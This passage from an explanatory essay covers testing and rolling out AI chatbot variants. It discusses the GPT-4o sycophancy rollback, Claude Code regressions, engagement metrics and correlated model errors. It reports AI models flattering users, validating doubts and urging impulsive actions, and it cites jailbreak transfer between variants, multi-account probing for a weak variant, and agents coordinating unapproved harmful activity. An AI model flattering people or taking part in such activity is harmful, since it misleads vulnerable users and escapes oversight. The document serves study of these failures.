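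Memory complicates Google's method. If two groups return to the same chatbot after three months on different models, any difference in their behavior may come from habits the users formed or from notes the models stored about them. The developer could separate these causes by turning memory off for a random half of each group once both groups are back on the same chatbot.

### What people click and what they want

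Companies usually optimize recommenders for engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, because they can measure it on every visit. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when they saw the newest tweets first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users whether they wanted the tweets the algorithm chose.

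They recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. The table gives the algorithm's effects relative to the newest-first feed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary.

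| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Wanting such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm therefore did slightly better overall on what people said they wanted, but worse on politics. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed the political result. Most of these effects are modest. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated each feed at a single moment. Milli and colleagues note that a study following Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility.

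What people say they want is also an imperfect guide to their welfare. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each person rated highest, and it was less angry and less partisan. But it mostly left out hostility towards the reader's own side, and kept about as much hostility towards the other side.

For chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of three variants, each with at least a million prompts. One was the existing model, and the other two had been trained, moderately or aggressively, to earn "Love" reactions from users. The moderate variant got 9.7% more Love reactions than the existing model, and the aggressive one got 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and the largest gains came in emotional conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. A Love reaction doesn't show whether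 someone in a bad relationship got good advice, though some people may well prefer a warmer chatbot.

A developer can measure both by surveying a random sample of each variant's users. By the usual rule of thumb, about 500 answers per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.18 SD, and about 4,400 for one of 0.06 SD. Most engagement tests need far more people. The developer should also compare the groups' response rates, because if one variant drives unhappy users away, the ratings from those who remain will be misleadingly high.

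## Incident reports: what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of changes that made their products worse. They wrote these mostly after public complaints, and outsiders can check little of what they say. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of AI chatbots, notes that apart from a few company reports, there is little clarity about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. Companies also rarely write about tests that caught a fault in time, so these incidents can show how tests fail but not how often they do.

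### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which had received five major updates in about a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for each update the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them in one model, and then evaluated that model before release.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people and agree with them). OpenAI published no experiment that removed the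 changes one at a time.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the model and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff called HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

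OpenAI also had experts talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few subjective doubts against good test results, and it decided to release the model.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the sycophancy before the release and could have measured it.

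The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

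OpenAI rolled back from HH to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. They don't attribute the cases to HH, which was in general use for only a few days, with GG as the default before and after.

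### What a better test would have caught

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattery can improve all three, so a longer test might not have helped and could have made the case for HH look stronger. HH also won on daily return, and some of the people in the worst trouble were coming back for many hours a day. Fortune quotes the view that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. If that is right, HH's ratings would have fallen after a few weeks, but a longer test could still have favored HH on usage.

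The test may have been right about what most users liked, since the public complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who aren't a random sample. If one user in 100,000 complains publicly, a release to 500 million people produces 5,000 complaints, while a test on 500,000 produces five. So a full release can reveal a fault the company would hardly have noticed in the test, even if the average user feels the same about the model in both.

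The missing measurement would have taken little work. If 5% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new one's were sycophantic, reviewers would have needed about 450 randomly chosen answers from each model to detect the difference, by the usual rule of thumb. Reviewers should be people other than the users. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

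OpenAI's 2026 method of replaying old conversations could produce such answers without exposing any users to them. That would have been better still, because sycophancy is visible in the text of the answers.

Reviewers should record each model's rate as well as the difference, because a fault that the candidate shares with the control cancels out of the comparison, just as drift does. If the control was GG, an A/B test could show at most that HH flattered people more than GG, which already flattered them too much.

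Testing several candidates probably made the problem worse. Suppose five models vary in usefulness and flattery, and users' approval depends equally on both. On average, the model with the highest approval will be more useful and more flattering than a typical candidate, by 0.82 standard deviations each. With a single candidate there is no such selection. Testing more variants helps a developer only as far as its measure reflects what it wants, and also makes it more likely to choose a model that scores well because of the measure's flaws.

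A different parallel test, serving every combination of the three changes, could have shown which changes caused the trouble and whether any two did harm only together. There are eight combinations, from none of the changes to all three, and each would need its own training run. With two changes tested in four equal groups, detecting an interaction also takes four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size. OpenAI had already given the fully combined model to users, so measuring sycophancy in that model would have been enough to stop the release.

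### Expert judgement and metrics

In a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert, who trains language models, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI checks on the order of hundreds of signals before a release. Almost all looked good, and he thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a feeling. Models that seem odd are also common, and it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them.

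He still thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on data, and cites Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, who said, "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explains that the company has usually collected its data correctly but measured the wrong thing. That fits HH well, but Bezos's claim is harder to defend as a general rule, because people remember the cases where the doubters were right, and nobody publishes a list of models that made a tester uneasy but turned out to be good.

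Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and testers have doubts about 80% of harmful updates and 20% of sound ones. Then only 17% of the updates they doubt are harmful, so if every doubt stopped a release, the company would hold back nearly five sound updates for each harmful one. But the company can also respond to a doubt by taking a new measurement. If testers say a model is too eager to please, for example, reviewers can grade a few hundred of its answers for that.

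Lambert also rejects the idea that OpenAI was deliberately trying to keep people hooked. People who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him that they don't consider user retention at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the rate of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Both accounts can be true if researchers train the candidate models without considering retention and a product team then uses it to choose among them.

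### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with behaviour such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases add an "alpha" phase for volunteers to try a model before release.

OpenAI has clearly improved its measurements. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, gives two results for sycophancy. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also scored a random sample of the answers users received. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

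OpenAI lacked this measurement in April. The offline score fell 64%, close to the falls with real users. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy still was. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the scoring system in the A/B tests was similar, some of the improvement may come from the model learning which responses get good scores from that system.

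In October 2025 OpenAI published more test sets, including one on emotional reliance, along with an update it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts.

OpenAI also promised an opt-in testing phase and said it would block launches over behaviour, but it doesn't seem to have reported whether it ever ran the phase or named a launch that it blocked. An opt-in phase would also have a weakness, because volunteers may differ from the lonely or distressed users most at risk from flattery.

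The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's main incident report concerns Claude Code, its programming agent. From early March 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes. The underlying models were sound, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

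| Change | In service | Where it applied | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, unless the user chose another setting | Users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour | An investigation that took more than a week |
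| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and retested |

Anthropic cut the default reasoning effort to medium deliberately, trading some intelligence for speed. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. People often leave defaults alone, so this doesn't show that they preferred it. Anthropic restored high effort after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose speed for simple tasks.

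An A/B test could have informed that choice before the change reached everybody. Anthropic could have kept high effort for a random half of a small group of users, then compared how often people in each half corrected the agent's work or gave up on a task. Internal tests can measure how much a setting lowers the model's intelligence, but only users can show whether the extra speed makes up for it.

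The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned after an hour's break, but the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working while steadily losing the record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trials by staff.

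The third change limited the model to 25 words between actions and, unless a task needed more detail, 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic released the change with Opus 4.7 after several weeks of internal testing found no decline. During the investigation, the company ran a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model completes half of its tasks and its success rate then falls by 3 percentage points, detecting the drop takes about 4,400 tasks in each group. A popular product handles that many quickly, but someone has to judge whether each task succeeded. The instruction and Opus 4.7 also came out on the same day, so users had no earlier period with the new model but without the instruction to compare with.

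### Why the causes were hard to separate

From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the bug were both live. Some users had one problem, some had both and some had neither, depending on their settings and how long they had been inactive. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that at first it couldn't easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

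The overlap could also have hidden a successful repair. For three days after Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, anyone who returned to an old session still encountered the bug. Someone tracking only the number of complaints might have concluded that the effort setting had never been the problem.

A fault like this barely changes the average over all users. Suppose that 5% of sessions sit idle for over an hour, and that the bug raises the share of those sessions with a complaint from 10% to 20%. The share across all sessions then rises only from 10% to 10.5%, and detecting that takes nearly 60,000 sessions per group. Anthropic knew in advance that the change applied only to idle sessions. If it had kept a control group without the change and compared only the idle sessions, about 200 in each group would have been enough, which corresponds to about 4,100 sessions of all kinds per group.

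When Anthropic tried to reproduce the bug, an internal experiment with message queues also confused the results, and a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many staff were using a different build from the public one. In effect, Anthropic was running several variants without the fixed groups and records needed to compare them.

Some users tried to measure the decline themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Such habits are a better measure than ratings because they can change before anyone complains. But the audit compares sessions before and after the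 shift, so a change in the work people gave Claude could explain part of it. The symptoms do closely match the causes Anthropic identified.

InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the instructions to be brief were still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user got better results after adding a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script was meant to counter five faults, so the better results don't show which one mattered.

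Anthropic has since tightened its rules. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and keep testing what each line does. More of its staff will use the exact public build. It will gradually roll out any change that could make the model less intelligent, with a soak period to monitor the effects before going further.

A gradual rollout would have exposed fewer people to the bug. It would have revealed the cause only if Anthropic had also compared the affected sessions with a control, and the published rules mention neither a control group nor a record of which changes each user has. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain what had happened, while many users assumed the fault was their own. A public record of changes would have let them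 test their suspicions sooner.

### Hidden variants and labelled ones

Much the same thing had happened at Anthropic eight months earlier. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude, which overlapped in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one of them sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

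About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic already tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company wrote that it had no clear way to connect complaints to particular changes. It promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The faults of 2026 were in the Claude Code product, not the servers, and Anthropic's evaluations missed these at first too.

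OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also drew a wave of complaints in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation that found several small causes rather than one large one, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug, present in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. To narrow the search, the team removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off) and began removing 80 more. It also moved all OpenAI staff to the public setup and began linking each complaint to the exact hardware involved.

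Sixty switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, though only a tiny fraction would ever occur. A developer can still test each switch if software sets every switch at random for each user and records the settings with every conversation. The developer can then compare everyone who has a switch on with everyone who has it off, because the effects of the other switches will average out. A few harmless switches would still appear harmful by chance and need a retest. Without random assignment and records, removing switches makes sense.

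A less serious case shows how much a record helps. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. The company found its first real clue when it broke down the mentions by the personality users had chosen for the chatbot. One called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

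Users had picked the personality themselves, so this wasn't a randomised comparison, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may talk about goblins more. But OpenAI learned from it where to look. In training, the reward for the Nerdy style had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, so some goblin mentions remained after OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff noticed the goblin mentions as soon as they tried that model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

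### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, and old conversations with GPT-4o opened in the new model.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on how attached some people were to particular models. Within days he said GPT-4o would return for subscribers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that it was back in the menu by default for all paying users by 12 August. Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever removed it again.

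OpenAI switched abruptly from its earlier models to GPT-5, but it had run a parallel test first. Its sycophancy figures for GPT-5 came from A/B tests on real traffic before the launch. A developer can run a good A/B test on one question and still be surprised by effects the test didn't measure.

At least three things changed for users on the same day. They got a new model with a different manner, they lost the choice of the old ones, and a router began deciding whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) treats the router as central to the complaints. Altman said the router had made GPT-5 perform significantly worse at times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Someone who found GPT-5 worse may have disliked its tone or received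 an answer from the wrong model, and OpenAI had no clean way to tell from the launch which it was.

If OpenAI had released the whole system in phases, keeping some users on the old one, it would probably have found the router's fault while few people were affected, unless the fault appeared only under full load. If it had also given some users GPT-5 without the router, it could have told whether users were unhappy with the router or with the model itself.

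The attachment to GPT-4o would have been harder to detect. OpenAI later found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people based on the 800 million weekly users Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. If all of them turned against a new model, the overall satisfaction rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, and a slight improvement for everybody else would hide the drop. OpenAI could have looked separately at people who used GPT-4o for hours a day or for personal conversations. Even then, a test can't fully reproduce the public reaction when millions of people lose the same model at once.

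If OpenAI had detected users' attachment to GPT-4o, it would still have faced a difficult choice. GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement, GPT-5, on OpenAI's own test, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts consider GPT-5 safer. A test that measured only satisfaction among the most devoted users might well have favoured keeping GPT-4o.

After GPT-4o returned, paying customers could again choose between models, and Altman said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support GPT-4o. Usage can show how many people want a model, but not whether it is good for them. Comparing the wellbeing of each model's users wouldn't show that either, because they chose their model and may have differed to begin with. To find out, OpenAI would have to offer GPT-4o to a random portion of the people who ask for it, or compare wellbeing in some other way that doesn't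 depend on their choice.

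## Whether different models fail together

After OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o, everyone went back to the previous version, which also flattered people. If a developer runs several models and one has a hidden fault, only that model's users encounter it, and they can switch to another model. That would be a reason to run several models even if the developer learned nothing from comparing them, but it works only if the other models don't have the same fault.

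### What spreading the risk changes

The table covers four models that each have a 10% chance of a serious fault and each serve a quarter of the users. It compares unrelated faults with a fault that either all four models have or none do.

| Models with the fault | Users exposed | Chance if faults are independent | Chance if faults are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.6% | 90% |
| One | 25% | 29.2% | 0% |
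| Two | 50% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Three | 75% | 0.4% | 0% |
| All four | 100% | 0.01% | 10% |

If users are divided among four models that each have a 10% chance of a fault, an average of 10% of users are exposed, the same as if everyone had one model. This is true whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, the chance that everyone is exposed falls from 10% to 0.01%, while the chance that at least one user is exposed rises from 10% to 34%.

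Replacing one total failure with several partial ones gains nothing if exposing twice as many people does twice as much damage. It helps when the total failure would be worse than the partial ones combined, for example because a hospital would have no working model to switch to. Running a sound model beside a faulty one also makes the fault easier to notice.

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. For two models with fault rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their faults, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula

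P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two 10% risks and a correlation of 0.3, both models fail 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026) proves that the correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to determine how often more than two fail together. The four models above can illustrate this. Suppose that 30% of the time a single cause determines whether all four fail or none do, and that otherwise they fail independently. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.3, and all four fail together 3.0% of the time. If the four instead share a risk of failure that varies continuously, following a beta distribution, the pairs can have the same correlation, but all four fail together only 1.2% of the time. A developer who knows how often pairs of models fail together may therefore still badly underestimate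 the chance that all of them fail.

### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers had hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases.

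Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had revised carefully after an earlier experiment, for the shared faults they describe. In one case, more than one student forgot one of the two angles that three points can form when they lie on a straight line. Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

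Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, there were 429 on which at least two of these programs failed, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

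Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three that voted failed on 131. A developer that splits its traffic between models doesn't get this benefit, because each user gets only one model's answer, so the average user would still face 387 failures.

Nobody can check whether very rare faults are independent, as Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two models each fail dangerously in one conversation in a million, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same request about once in a trillion conversations. A product with 10 million conversations a day would take about 270 years to reach a trillion.

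### The same wrong answers

The largest comparison of language models' mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

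These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often models fail together. Other studies have measured this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models grade the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole set. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, about 5%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems the true rate is uncertain, but the underestimate is consistent with the theory.

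Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates. It flagged 5.5% of the questions as suspect, and removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%. The 15 models' errors on the same questions still had a correlation of roughly 0.65.

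Better models may make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree more in their errors even when they come from different companies and have different designs, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Code seems to be an exception. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems, and the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The results may differ because Nogueira and colleagues counted which tests a program failed, while Kim and colleagues counted which wrong option a model chose. All the models' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must handle, and a developer's own tests may well miss those.

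### Variants from one laboratory

Two variants from the same developer often start from the same base model, the network produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. They usually also share later training data, the reward signals that shape their behaviour and the tests used to decide when they are ready. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that even models from different companies overlap in public training text, base models and test suites, so coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models fail independently. Variants from the same developer should overlap far more than models from different companies do.

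Most measurements point that way, though the differences are smaller than one might expect.

| Study | Measure | Same family or source | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | correlation of errors in judging false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Ron and colleagues | pairs of failing programs that failed on identical cases | 65% | 55% |
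| Nogueira and colleagues | share of the possible gain from five-way voting achieved | 24% | 44% |

The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models in how much their errors overlap. Most of these comparisons also count a company's small and large models, or its old and new ones, as one family, whereas two variants trained from the same base model are more closely related.

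The best evidence on variants of one base model comes from small models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts that got past two models' safety training correlated at 0.98 when the models shared a base model, 0.81 when their base models came from separate training runs on the same data, and 0.78 when the data differed too. If large models behave the same way, four variants of one base model offer little protection against a shared weakness. A separate base model would offer more, but training one costs far more than adjusting an existing one.

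Mistakes in a developer's training process can also affect several models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error at Anthropic affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error exposed some of the models' written reasoning to the reward system, though Anthropic had meant to keep it out of training, and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which spread in a similar way. During training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy setting as with it. Some of the models' answers then became training data, which could pass the habit on to later models.

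Using a model from a different family helps little if that model is less accurate. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. By the formula above, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Staying within the family but cutting one model's error rate from 20% to 15% reduces it to 8.1%. Similarly, in Gorbett and colleagues' data, choosing models from different families made almost no consistent difference to how often both accepted a false claim.

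A developer that still wants variety should measure how its models fail instead of assuming that models with different names fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026) describe one way to do this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compressed the answers of 38 models to measure how much structure each pair shared. Majority voting in groups of five models chosen for sharing little structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in equally capable groups. The gain is real but modest, and it again depends on voting.

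### People whom every system fails

Correlated errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease. Hiring decisions as a whole can get worse when all employers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each employer on its own.

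Their result is theoretical, but the situation is realistic. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, use the same service to screen job applications. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022) tested whether shared components make systems fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a base model had mixed results, which depended on how developers adapted it.

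Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which ranked the same real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have been. Using different models therefore left much of the overlap in rejections in place. The 20% figure doesn't measure unfair rejections, because some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job and all the firms used the same job description.

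Raghavan has since become more doubtful about the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. Doubt is reasonable in hiring, where jobs are limited and one applicant's rejection leaves a place for another. But nobody gains this way when every chatbot gives a patient the same wrong advice.

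Variety can help that patient only if they can ask a second model and it answers differently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the second model often won't. On legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so someone who checked a wrong answer against another model could easily become more confident in it. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

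### When a small traffic share doesn't limit harm

A small share limits harm when a fault strikes users at random. Someone who wants help with a crime is looking for the fault, and needs only the weakest variant. If a variant has a share s of accounts, a person who opens n accounts reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the developer puts 1% of accounts on the variant, someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of reaching it, and someone with 300 has a 95% chance. If the developer randomly assigns requests instead of accounts, a single account has the same 63% chance after 100 requests.

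The developer can make this harder by tying assignment to a verified phone number or payment card, or by keeping new accounts on the control. Keeping new accounts on the control excludes new users from the test, and they may behave differently from existing users. Neither measure stops someone who already has an account on the weak variant.

Independent faults are a disadvantage against such a person. In the four-model example, the chance that at least one model is weak is 34% if their faults are independent and 10% if they are shared. Variety makes it less likely that all the models fail ordinary users at once, but it also gives an attacker more chances to find a way in than a single model would.

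The number of victims may also depend little on the number of users. If one person uses a variant to break into a hospital's computers, the damage depends on how many patients the hospital has, and most of them may never have used the product. Dangerous instructions can also keep circulating after the developer withdraws the model that wrote them. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused to take part. A few hundred agents would be a tiny share of a large product's traffic.

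### The same safety checks for every variant

A developer can hold every variant to the same safety standard before anyone uses it, so that even the weakest variant is as safe as the standard requires. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault, and the checks catch 90% of faulty models and never reject a sound one. A model that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being faulty. If four independent models pass, the chance that at least one is faulty is 4.3%, which is less than half the risk of a single unchecked model but about four times that of a single checked one.

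Checks help only with the faults they can detect. When all the models go through the same checks, those checks can miss the same kinds of fault in each one. OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o candidates, for example, did not measure flattery. The faults that remain may be the ones the models have in common. About half the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. They suggested, as one explanation, that testing catches individual slips more easily than mistakes that come from a common misunderstanding.

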